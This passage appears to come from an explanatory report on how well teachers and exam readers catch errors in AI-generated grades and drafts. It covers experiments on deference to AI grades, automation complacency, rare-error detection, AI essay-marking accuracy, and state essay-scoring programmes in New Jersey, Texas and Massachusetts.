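Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, both when it was harsh and when it was generous. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the gap between what teachers said about AI and what they did was the most surprising finding. The lower ratings are also hard to reconcile with the mediation analysis. The path through ability is the product of two numbers, the change in the ability rating when the grader is labelled "AI" and the change in the remaining error when the ability rating goes up. If the AI label lowers the rating, the product can be positive only if teachers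 with a low opinion of the grader left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label went with higher perceived competence in the harsh case, but their own average ratings were lower for the AI.

Teachers rated the harsh AI about the same as the generous one, which suggests they didn't take strictness for competence. They rated the harsh colleague lower than the generous one, so the AI's ratings came closer to the colleague's in the harsh case mainly because teachers thought less of the colleague. Teachers may have felt freer to overrule a colleague they considered unfair, in which case the label effect would reflect attitudes to harsh colleagues as much as attitudes to AI.

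Teachers may instead have graded slightly more strictly when they thought an AI was involved. If nearly all their grades fell between the 5 and the fair grade, good work averaged about 6.6 under a colleague's name and 6.4 under the AI's, while poor work averaged about 3.9 and 3.8. Slightly lower grades for all work would be further from an 8 and closer to a 2, which would produce the pattern in the table without any extra deference to AI. The difference for poor work is too uncertain to confirm this, but the strictness explanation fits the averages at least as well as the competence explanation.

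The result also depends on which outcome is measured. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the experiment's public registration, describes a plan to measure how close 600 teachers' grades came to the first grader's. It doesn't mention separate harsh and generous cases. In the raw figures, averaged over both cases, teachers' grades were only about 0.04 marks closer to the 5 when an AI had supposedly set it. The finding about harsh grades may well be right, but another team should repeat the experiment before schools base a policy on it.

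The researchers call the mediation results only suggestive, because teachers gave their ratings after seeing who had supposedly set the grade, and because something the survey didn't measure could have influenced both the ratings and the grades. They propose testing this more directly by varying the grader's track record and seeing whether teachers override the grader less when they have reason to think it competent.

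### Younger and more technical teachers

The AI label made the most difference among teachers who were under 51 (0.46 marks), had a postgraduate degree (0.44), taught humanities (0.53) or rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). It made little or no detectable difference among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these contrasts because the confidence intervals overlap for some of them, including age. "Lower" literacy is also relative, since the median self-rating was 4 out of 5.

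Monash University's publicity piece, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, omits the study's caution and describes younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as "the least likely to challenge a harsh AI-generated grade". The subgroup figures don't show that, because they measure how much more error each group left uncorrected when a grade was labelled as AI-generated than when it carried a colleague's name. Young teachers could show a large difference because they corrected colleagues' harsh grades very thoroughly and the AI's harsh grades fairly thoroughly, and they might still have corrected the AI's grades more often than older teachers did.

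### What a seven-minute survey leaves out

Each teacher had one grade to correct, with no other work waiting, no deadline and no real student who would receive the result. They also had a list of right and wrong answers, which left them little marking to do. Goulas and colleagues designed the task this way so that a wrong final grade would reflect reluctance to override rather than difficulty judging the work. In ordinary marking, teachers also have to find the errors, and they may be tired. The researchers point out that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers rely more on the AI or form stronger judgements of their own. But teachers whose grades go to real students have more reason to care than those in the study, whose effort earned €0.50 for charity.

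A middling grade for very good or very poor work is a realistic error. In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), three leading AI systems graded more than 750 undergraduate essays. They matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. The teachers in the Greek experiment had an easier job than most reviewers will, because an essay doesn't come with a list of which parts are right.

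Members of the same team have registered two further trials that would fill some of these gaps, but neither has posted results. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade several short pieces of work with no suggestion, with an AI's grade, or with an AI's grade and a one-sentence reason. The published experiment had no group without a suggestion. Some of the AI's grades would be wrong, so the trial would also show whether teachers can tell right grades from wrong ones. It was due to finish in January 2026.

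The larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), gives each of 3,000 teachers a real student's handwritten answers to mark. A thousand work without AI, a thousand can consult an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand get a trained assistant whose guidance is consistently fair for half of them and consistently harsh for the rest. The researchers also vary the name on the student's work to see whether AI reduces or increases bias between students. Comparing grades given with the harsh assistant to those given without AI would show how much harsh advice changes a grade. The planned end date was 10 July 2026, but the registry still lists the trial as in development, and in August Monash Business School described research on AI and grading bias as a future project.

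### Tutors judging praise with a wrong AI label

One experiment with published results included a condition without AI. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge how a tutor had praised a student for solving a mathematics problem. They counted praise as effective if it was sincere and specific and credited the student's effort, so "good job" didn't qualify. All participants first completed a short training module. Two senior tutors had already labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

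Participants judged 20 pieces of praise with each of five screens. One screen had no AI. The others showed a verdict from GPT-4 alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The researchers made four verdicts in each set wrong, and three of these rejected good praise. The first five verdicts were always right, to stop participants losing confidence in the AI early on.

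| What participants saw | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Public wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Public wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reason | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

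When the screen showed only GPT-4's verdict, tutors accepted 66% of the wrong verdicts and members of the public accepted 75.5%. Chen and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the first row of the table shows that people working without GPT-4 were also wrong about half the time on these items, no better than chance. Seeing the wrong verdict therefore raised the tutors' error rate by 14 percentage points and the public's by 22. A reviewer is least useful on items like these, which are hard for both people and machines. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per screen, so the individual rates are coarse, although the differences between working with and without AI were statistically significant.

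Overall, reviewing the AI's verdicts added more errors than it removed. When given the verdict alone, the average tutor corrected 1.4 of the 4 wrong verdicts but overturned 3.3 of the 16 right ones. This left 5.9 errors in every 20 verdicts, compared with 4 if the tutor had accepted them all. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if more than about 38% of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Members of the public also did worse than the AI on its own, but by a smaller margin because they overruled it less often.

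### What a written reason does to the reviewer

In this experiment, neither kind of AI explanation significantly improved accuracy, though explanations might be expected to help reviewers see where the AI's reasoning fails. A written reason made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Tutors' acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from 66% to 75%, while their false corrections fell from 21% to 16%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

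Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. The likely reason is that a highlighted phrase only directs the reviewer's attention, while a fluent paragraph contains an argument the reviewer has to rebut. If so, this is mildly good news for tools such as FeedbackWriter, which highlights passages as well as drafting comments.

Explanations also take time. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on an item when they saw only the verdict and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw an explanation of any kind, and the public's times were similar. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants in an experiment try harder than busy teachers would, and ask whether overloaded teachers would skip the explanation and follow the verdict. If they did, the explanation could not persuade them, but the school would be relying on checks that teachers were not making.

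### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Chen and colleagues call their results a paradox of expertise because the experienced tutors resisted wrong advice better than the public but scored lower overall. However, the tutors weren't very expert. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged 69.6% of the items correctly, compared with 71.4% for the public. They differed from the public in being more willing to disagree with the AI.

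When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors rejected 34% of the wrong verdicts and 21% of the right ones, while the public rejected 24.5% and 13%. In signal detection terms, both groups had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, where 0 means objecting at random. The tutors caught more errors only because they objected more often, which also led them to reject more correct verdicts. Without AI, both groups' own judgements separated the same two kinds of item slightly better, with a d′ of roughly 0.65. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that seeing the verdict made people worse at a distinction they could partly make by themselves.

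More senior professionals can also misjudge when to object. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they required and could consult an AI's classification. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right 29.4% of the time. The scheme has more than two categories, so both may have been wrong in some of the other cases, and the teachers may have rejected a correct classification in fewer than 70.6% of disagreements. Still, a school couldn't assume that the AI was wrong whenever such teachers overrode it.

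In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), experienced graders agreed more closely with reference scores when they could see a language model's scores and explanations. Their agreement was 0.71 without this help and 0.77 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The automated scoring system scored 0.73 on its own on the same essays. Novices with the same help reached roughly the level of experts.

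Unaided, the essay graders were nearly as accurate as the model, whereas the tutors were about ten percentage points less accurate than the AI they were supposed to correct. Expertise seems to help when reviewers can judge the work well enough to recognise a bad suggestion, which a job title or training doesn't guarantee. The essay graders also saw how confident the model was in each score. They rated this the most useful part of the system, at 4.8 out of 5, and said it alerted them to essays that needed a closer look.

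## Do teachers check less as time passes or the workload grows?

Teachers probably check AI output less carefully as they get used to it, but the evidence comes mostly from flight simulators, medical scans and computer search tasks. None of the classroom studies described so far both placed known errors among the AI's drafts and followed the same teachers for weeks, so none could show teachers catching fewer errors over time.

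Reviewers can become less attentive because they are tired, because they have come to trust software that is so often right, because errors are so rare that they stop expecting any, or because they have other work to do. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. A break, for example, helps with tiredness but not with misplaced trust.

### Tiredness within a marking session

People who watch for rare signals get worse at spotting them the longer they watch, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after about half an hour, and Bainbridge's limit on effective watching comes from this finding. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites Mackworth's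 work and distinguishes the vigilance decrement from complacency.

Reviewing drafts is easier than watching a dial in one respect, because a draft stays on the screen until the teacher clicks, while a double step on the dial is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about X-ray screening, where the image remains until the reader chooses to move on. A tired teacher can therefore look again, but may also decide sooner that they have looked enough.

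The best classroom evidence on tiredness comes from ordinary marking. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) found that on Canvas, a widely used course-management system, work graded later received lower scores, harsher comments and more requests for regrading. Canvas lists students by surname by default, and when graders kept that order, students whose surnames began with A were graded 8th on average and those with Z 40th.

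The effect on scores was small. The University of Michigan's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), which describes the same research, reports that students early in the alphabet scored 0.3 points out of 100 higher than when graders used a random order, and students late in the alphabet scored 0.3 lower. The gap reversed for the roughly 5% of graders who worked from Z to A, which is good evidence that the order caused it. The 0.6-point gap is far smaller than the error that the Greek teachers left in place after seeing a colleague's harsh grade, which is equivalent to about 14 points on the same scale.

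The researchers suspect fatigue, but graders may also change their standards as they learn what the class can do. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 online workers each rated five items, with every possible order represented. The two weakest items received lower ratings the later they appeared, while the best item received somewhat higher ones. Raters seem to hold back extreme scores until they have seen more of the items. Five items are too few to tire anyone, but this habit could still lower the average score of later work because the weak items lost more than the best one gained.

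*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) found no order effect when students graded classmates' projects, but each session had at most 12 projects, so the students had little time to get tired. The regrade requests on Canvas are also inconclusive. Pei and colleagues take them as a sign that grading quality fell, but a student with a lower mark has more reason to complain even if the mark is fair.

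It is also unclear how tiredness would affect teachers who review AI-suggested marks. The Canvas graders became stricter, but these teachers might well become more accepting when tired, because approving a mark takes one click and changing it means finding a reason.

### Trust matters most when people are busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that trust in a machine can make people worse at monitoring it. Forty people used a flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to spot the ones it missed. The system's detection rate stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

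After about 20 minutes, the people with the steady system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Operators get new reasons to check a machine when its performance rises and falls, but not when it stays the same. This could also apply to a chat tutor that handles fractions well week after week. The teacher may have stopped checking closely by the time the class starts probability, where the tutor makes more mistakes.

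But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. Trust led them to miss failures when they also had to fly the plane. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, reached the same conclusion about competing tasks. People with several tasks probably take attention away from whatever seems least likely to go wrong. A teacher reviewing AI drafts in a noisy class would probably pay less attention to the drafts.

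Later research gives mixed support. In further flight simulations, people monitored the system less well as they gained experience with it, which fits the idea that trust builds up. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested a related prediction, that people's minds wander more when automation is reliable, and found that mind wandering didn't depend on reliability. But the experiment had only 16 participants, and complacent people may be concentrating hard on another task rather than daydreaming.

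Busy people may also be slow to notice that a system has changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that under a heavy workload, people may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it. The experiment gave participants only one task, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, a teacher who tested an AI grader carefully in September could still be relying on that test in exam season, after the company has replaced the model.

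### LearnLM's tutors with more chats open

The LearnLM trial offers some classroom evidence on both trust and workload. Over the seven weeks, the tutors came to like having AI drafts, and their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5. Of the 17 tutors, 14 chose "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature. One said she "got to the point of being disappointed" when a session had no AI suggestions.

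After the trial, the researchers ran a small simulation to see how many chats a tutor could manage. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played students and opened a new chat every minute. A run ended when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or the pretend students saw more than a minute of inactivity. At that point, tutors who wrote every message themselves had 2.3 chats open on average, and tutors who revised LearnLM's drafts had 3.5.

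Supervised sessions also lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, so output rose less than the number of open chats did. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates that tutors could complete 41 sessions an hour with LearnLM's drafts and 35 without. That is about 87 seconds of a tutor's time per session with drafts and 102 without. Tutors who don't have to type could easily save 15 seconds without checking any less.

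A supervised session had about eight drafts, so a tutor working at full capacity still had only about 11 seconds for each one, including the time to read what the student had just written. That is enough time to spot an arithmetic slip, but tight for looking back at the student's earlier answer.

All of this is what we would expect if tutors were relying on LearnLM more and more. It doesn't show that they missed errors, because nobody recorded how many drafts in the simulation were wrong or what the tutors did with them. The simulation also couldn't have detected careless checking, because a tutor who approved every draft unread would rarely have left a student waiting and so would have appeared to have an excellent capacity for supervision.

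The disappointed tutor may have preferred an easier job. Tutors also said that LearnLM asked good questions they hadn't thought of, but they could have valued its drafts and still read every word. The platform logged every draft and every tutor's decision, so the researchers could compare approval rates in the first and last weeks. The published approval rate covers the whole trial, and even weekly rates wouldn't show how many errors got through.

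### When wrong answers become rare

As AI improves, reviewers see fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This happens even when people are alert and have no other tasks.

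*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had seen one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

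Psychologists disagree about how easy these misses are to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often see the rare target but answer "no" too quickly out of habit. People who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes later attempts to reduce the effect as mostly unsuccessful. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to wandering attention, which the chance to correct an answer wouldn't fix. If hasty answers cause many of the misses, teachers who approve marks before releasing them have an advantage over chat tutors, since they can reopen a mark before anyone sees it.

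Experts miss rare targets too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

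People miss more of the things they almost never see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game about baggage screening, spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The LearnLM researchers found factual errors in about 0.1% of drafts. If tutors behaved like the players, they would have missed most of these errors.

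The LearnLM tutors probably did better than people searching for rare targets, who say "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row until the answer becomes automatic. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, mostly for pacing and style, so approving never became their only response. But a tutor who is reading for style may not be checking the facts. An experiment could test whether stylistic editing helps or hinders fact-checking by planting the same factual errors in drafts that need a lot of stylistic editing and in drafts that need almost none.

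Teachers also get less feedback than most participants in laboratory studies, and they seldom learn that a draft they approved was wrong. The laboratory results may therefore overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants were told after each image whether they had been right, presumably because they learned from hundreds of confirmed "no" answers to keep saying no. In some classification tasks without feedback, people have done the reverse and broadened their definition of the target as it became rarer. A teacher might similarly start to treat a clumsy sentence as a mistake once real mistakes had nearly disappeared. The teacher's edit rate would then stay high while the number of useful corrections fell.

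Better AI can still reduce the number of wrong answers that reach students, even if teachers become worse at catching them. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare. But because there were so few targets to miss in the second case, the share of all images with a missed target fell from 3.5% (0.5 × 0.07) to 0.3% (0.01 × 0.30). The human check does become less valuable, and a school can't count on teachers to catch 93% of errors in normal use because they did so in a training session full of errors.

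### The errors that better AI graders make

AI grading in 2026 can be very good, and its remaining errors are hard to spot when reviewing one paper at a time. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent mark 60 handwritten midterm exams from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. The answers mixed Arabic and English and included drawings. The agent finished in about 45 minutes, so a teacher reviewing at the same pace would have about 45 seconds per paper.

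AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the papers without seeing the AI's marks. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The AI's totals averaged 12.13 out of 20, which was 0.68 marks higher than AlGhamdi's average of 11.45. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, since adding 0.68 to every paper would leave the correlation unchanged. The average gap, ignoring direction, was 0.85 marks, so about nine-tenths of the total difference came from papers where the AI gave the higher mark.

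These errors were small and systematic, but they weren't rare. AlGhamdi and the AI differed by at least half a mark on 116 of the 440 items (26%). AlGhamdi then re-examined those items and changed some marks, including 11 of AlGhamdi's own and only 7 of the AI's, before calculating the published figures, so the original agreement was probably a little worse. AlGhamdi raised eight of the 11 to match the AI's marks. The original marks may well have been mistakes, though seeing the AI's marks could also have influenced the re-examination.

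The two markers agreed on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but on only 65% of short written answers and 55% of drawings. On two questions about refresh rate and frame rate, their agreement was not far above chance. The AI had given marks for correct definitions of hertz and frames per second, but the question required students to deal with a friend's misleading advice. A teacher who skims such an answer will also see the right technical terms, and may agree with the AI's mark because of them.

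A total of 12 looks reasonable on a paper that deserves 11.5, so a teacher who reviews papers individually is unlikely to notice the excess. Yet if grade bands were two marks wide and totals were spread evenly, an extra 0.68 marks would lift about a third of students into a higher band. AlGhamdi had marked the papers independently, so comparing the averages made the excess obvious, even with only 20 papers.

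Other courses would leave a reviewer much more to correct. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Their paper, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gives the full results of the Cambridge-led research mentioned earlier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human markers, the best method scored 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) compared six AI set-ups with human graders on 28 discrete mathematics exams. The highest correlation for total scores was 0.58.

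AlGhamdi used the same model as Corsi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, so the model alone can't explain the gap between their results. The exam had a detailed marking scheme and many short answers, and the instructor who wrote the course supplied the reference marks. Markers have more room to disagree about essays, and Corsi and colleagues cite studies of UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Newer models will probably do better on all of these tasks, but a teacher can't infer the AI's error rate in one course from its record in another. A teacher who has good reason to trust an AI's multiple-choice marking could easily extend that trust to its essay marking.

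The three essay models also made the same mistakes, marking weak work too high and strong work too low, so averaging their marks didn't remove the error. A school therefore can't count on a second AI to catch the first one's mistakes. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify the bad marks either, although graders in the earlier essay-scoring study found confidence ratings very useful. Overmarked weak essays are a particular worry because the Greek teachers corrected less of the error when a grade was too high.

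### When fewer edits are a good sign

A falling edit rate may mean that teachers have stopped checking or that the AI has stopped making mistakes. The invented figures below, which leave out edits for style, show why a school can't tell from the edit rate which has happened.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Start of term | Later, if the AI improves | Later, if the teacher drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 10 | 40 |
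| Wrong drafts that the teacher corrects | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong drafts sent to students | 8 | 2 | 32 |

In both later cases, the teacher makes 8 corrections per 1,000 drafts, down from 32. But students receive 16 times as many wrong drafts in one case as in the other. Michigan's teaching assistants reversed fewer of the AI's judgements on the second essay, probably because the rubric was clearer, but the counts alone would look the same if the assistants had lost interest.

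Teachers may also have good reason to check less when errors are rare. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and catches 80% of errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the teacher spends about 21 minutes for each error caught. If 0.1% are wrong, it takes about seven hours. Most schools would find a better use for seven hours of a teacher's time if the drafts are hints on practice questions, but they might not if the drafts are final exam grades. Drift is a problem because the teacher gradually stops looking without anyone deciding that they should, while the school goes on telling parents that a person checks everything.

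To tell the cases apart, a school needs to measure the AI and the teacher separately. A second read of a random sample of drafts each month would show whether the AI's error rate was falling. Planting errors in the drafts at the start and end of term would show whether the teacher's catch rate was falling, provided the errors were equally hard to spot each time. The mammography researchers did something similar with their 50 planted cancers.

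Detecting a decline in checking takes more seeded errors than a school might expect. If one teacher sees 20 at the start of term and 20 at the end, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% would only just stand out from chance. Pooling results from several teachers would reveal a smaller decline, but could hide one teacher who had stopped checking altogether. Viewing times are easier to collect and could help explain a change. If teachers still opened the student's work but missed more seeded errors, tiredness or misplaced trust would be a more likely cause than lack of time.

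## How do exam programmes keep human readers in essay scoring, and what do those readers catch?

Several American states that once had people read every exam essay now let software score most of them. People still read about a tenth to a third of the essays, both to measure the software's accuracy and to score the ones it handles badly. These readers often don't know the software's score, unlike the Greek teachers, who corrected a grade they could already see. But when software misscored about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts in 2025, a classroom teacher noticed, rather than one of these readers.

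### How people and machines share the scoring

In the most thorough arrangement, a person and a machine score every essay independently. Jeffrey Hauger, who directed New Jersey's state tests until 2018, says in GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that the state used this system from around 2016. A second person read the essay if the two scores were far apart, a step testing companies call adjudication. If the rule is to adjudicate gaps of two points or more, an essay with a 0 from the machine and a 6 from the reader gets another reading, but one with a 4 and a 5 doesn't. This process misses scores that are only slightly wrong and mistakes that the person and the machine both make.

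A machine can also be used only to check the human reader. For many years, the GRE, a test for applicants to American graduate schools, used a program called e-rater this way. A trained reader scored each essay, and then e-rater did. If the two scores agreed closely, the student received the reader's score. If they didn't, a second person read the essay and the student received the average of the two human scores. E-rater could trigger another reading but could not set a mark, which limited the harm its flaws could do. ETS, the company behind e-rater, has found that the program scores AI-written essays higher than human raters do. Such essays tend to have polished language even when the argument is thin. Under the GRE's arrangement, an inflated e-rater score would at worst have led to an extra human reading.

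Programmes save much more money when the machine's score stands alone and people re-score a sample. *Automated Engines Score Essays Like Humans* (Ravipati, 2016) describes the plan of PARCC, a group of states that shared tests. Machines would score about two-thirds of the essays that year and people would score the rest. About 10% of all responses, chosen at random, would get a second score as a precaution.

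The other option is to send people the essays that the scoring engine is most likely to get wrong. The engine can estimate how likely its score is to match a human reader's. An essay that falls between a 3 and a 4 gets a low estimate and goes to a person. Rhode Island did this in 2025, according to Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026). Expert readers scored the 10% of essays in which the engine had the least confidence, and people also read essays that were off-topic, largely copied or extremely long. Readers probably correct more errors per hour this way than they would by reading a random sample. But they see mainly hard cases, so their corrections are poor evidence of the engine's accuracy on the rest, and nobody reads the essays that it misscored with high confidence.

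### What a reader learns by not seeing the score

Suppose a machine scores 100 of 1,000 essays wrongly. An accurate reader who can't see its scores will disagree with it on all 100. A reader who sees the scores first and accepts 40 of the wrong ones will report only 60 errors. The exam programme would then estimate the machine's error rate at 6% instead of 10%.

If readers can see the machine's scores, careless ones will agree with all of them, and the machine will appear to be getting better. Hiding the scores makes carelessness easier to detect, because careless readers will then disagree with the machine more often and a supervisor will notice. This is the main reason to prefer a blind second read as evidence, even though it takes as long as marking the essay from scratch.

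The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes blind human scoring in the state's reading and writing tests. Readers don't see the scoring engine's score, and their own score always replaces it. Two people read each essay that the system sends for human scoring, and each gives one score for ideas and another for conventions such as grammar. If they differ by more than one point on either scale, an expert settles that score.

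When a human reader who hasn't seen the engine's score disagrees with it, either could be wrong, because human readers also disagree with each other. On two short reading questions scored from 0 to 3 in the shared Massachusetts and Rhode Island scoring pool, two human readers gave exactly the same score 61% of the time on one question and 57% on the other. Agreement between reader and engine doesn't prove that the score is right either. If human readers give too much credit for length, an engine trained on their scores will probably do the same, and the two will agree on an inflated score.

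Exam contractors also check their readers far more closely than any school or university described so far checked its teachers. In Rhode Island, a reader had to match at least seven of ten known scores, with no score off by more than a point, before scoring a question. The system then mixed in answers with known scores, equal to 5% of the reader's workload, which the reader couldn't tell from ordinary ones, the same idea as a seeded error. If the results were unsatisfactory, supervisors voided the reader's scores and sent the answers to someone else. For questions that only people scored, a second reader independently scored a random 10% of the answers.

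### From a reader for every essay to a reader for one in four

New Jersey used to have one person and one machine score each essay, but it came to rely more on machines under Governor Phil Murphy. By 2025, a machine alone scored about 90% of student essays. In 2026, the state introduced new tests from the company Cambium, which had assumed in its proposal that trained readers would score 25% of responses. If that assumption held, people read a larger share of students' writing than they had the year before, although news coverage presented the change as a move to AI scoring.

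The 2016 figures are less certain because Hauger's recollection that a person read everything doesn't match the plan for PARCC, the tests New Jersey used at the time, to have machines score two-thirds of essays. States could ask for more human scoring, which may explain the difference. Scott Marion of the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit consulting firm, told GovTech that he was comfortable with machines scoring about 80% of writing, as long as people back them up.

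Texas made the change more abruptly. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that the state began using a scoring engine for open-ended answers in December 2023, with people reviewing about a quarter of them. A state education agency spokesperson said that scoring every answer by hand would take four to five times as many readers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 (San Angelo LIVE!, *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading*, 2026), so the extra cost would be at most about $6 per student.

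In spring 2024, people scored 2.74 million of the 9.69 million answers, according to the agency's figures.

| How the answer got its final score | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person scored it as part of the random sample | 0.93 million | 10% |
| A person scored it because the engine had low confidence | 1.59 million | 16% |
| A person scored it because the answer or its score was unusual | 0.22 million | 2% |
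| The machine's score stood alone | 6.95 million | 72% |

The random sample shows how well the engine agrees with readers. The company that runs the engine also retrains it on part of the sample during the test season, then re-scores every answer with the new version. The engine agreed with readers less well on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that it was sending people the right ones.

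But the random sample leaves out some essays. The system automatically gives a zero to any essay that has eight words or fewer, or that mostly copies the passage or the question, and no person reads it. These and similar rules applied to about 16% of third-grade essays, or roughly 56,000. Most of the zeros are probably right, since an eight-word essay can't earn much. But if a filter wrongly rejected a child's essay for quoting too much of the passage, the error wouldn't show up in the comparison with human readers.

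### What Texas schools found when they asked for a second look

Texas schools can ask for a person to re-score a student's answer. They made 2,758 such requests for reading in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to publicity from superintendents and the press. Human scorers raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 requests.

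The count of corrections is poor evidence against the machine. The machine had originally scored 58% of the answers whose scores went up, and people had scored the other 42%. But the machine scores about three-quarters of all answers and people only about a quarter, so corrections were roughly twice as common per answer for human scores as for machine scores. This doesn't show that people are the worse scorers, because the system sends them the hardest answers, and schools chose which scores to challenge.

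Some of the corrections may not reflect errors. About one request in five led to a higher score in 2026, which is about what a school might get by asking another competent reader to score the same answers. On the short reading questions in the Massachusetts and Rhode Island pool, two human readers disagreed about 40% of the time, so a second reader would have given a higher score to roughly one answer in five, even if nobody had chosen which answers to send. The tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

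Dallas's results are harder to explain this way. The district sent 4,600 tests for rescoring in 2024, and 44% came back with higher scores; in 2025, nearly 40% did. Among the third-grade tests, 85% improved. Dallas had to pay $50 for each test that didn't improve, so it had good reason to pick the scores that looked most wrong, and the 85% can't be read as an error rate for third-grade essays in general. It is still well beyond ordinary disagreement between readers, which suggests that district staff who look for suspicious scores can find a real cluster of errors. Statewide, the success rate seems to have fallen from about 31% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, as one would expect if districts sent the most obvious cases first and more doubtful ones later.

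San Angelo LIVE! reports that fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers changed, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody rescored most of the answers. Rescoring also finds mainly scores that are too low, since a school has no reason to pay to recheck a score that is too high. The Gilmer Mirror (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, reports that about 27,200 students received additional credit that year and 11 districts' state ratings rose. The student total presumably includes subjects other than reading.

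### The Lowell essay that went from 0 to 6

Massachusetts tested machine scoring for years before relying on it. *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), from the state's education department (DESE), describes how the state had an engine re-score answers to one essay question from 2017 and then close to 400,000 answers from 2018. The engine met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. Notices listed in DESE's *Student Assessment Updates* mention changes to scoring in spring 2024 and a new testing contract with new computer systems from 2025.

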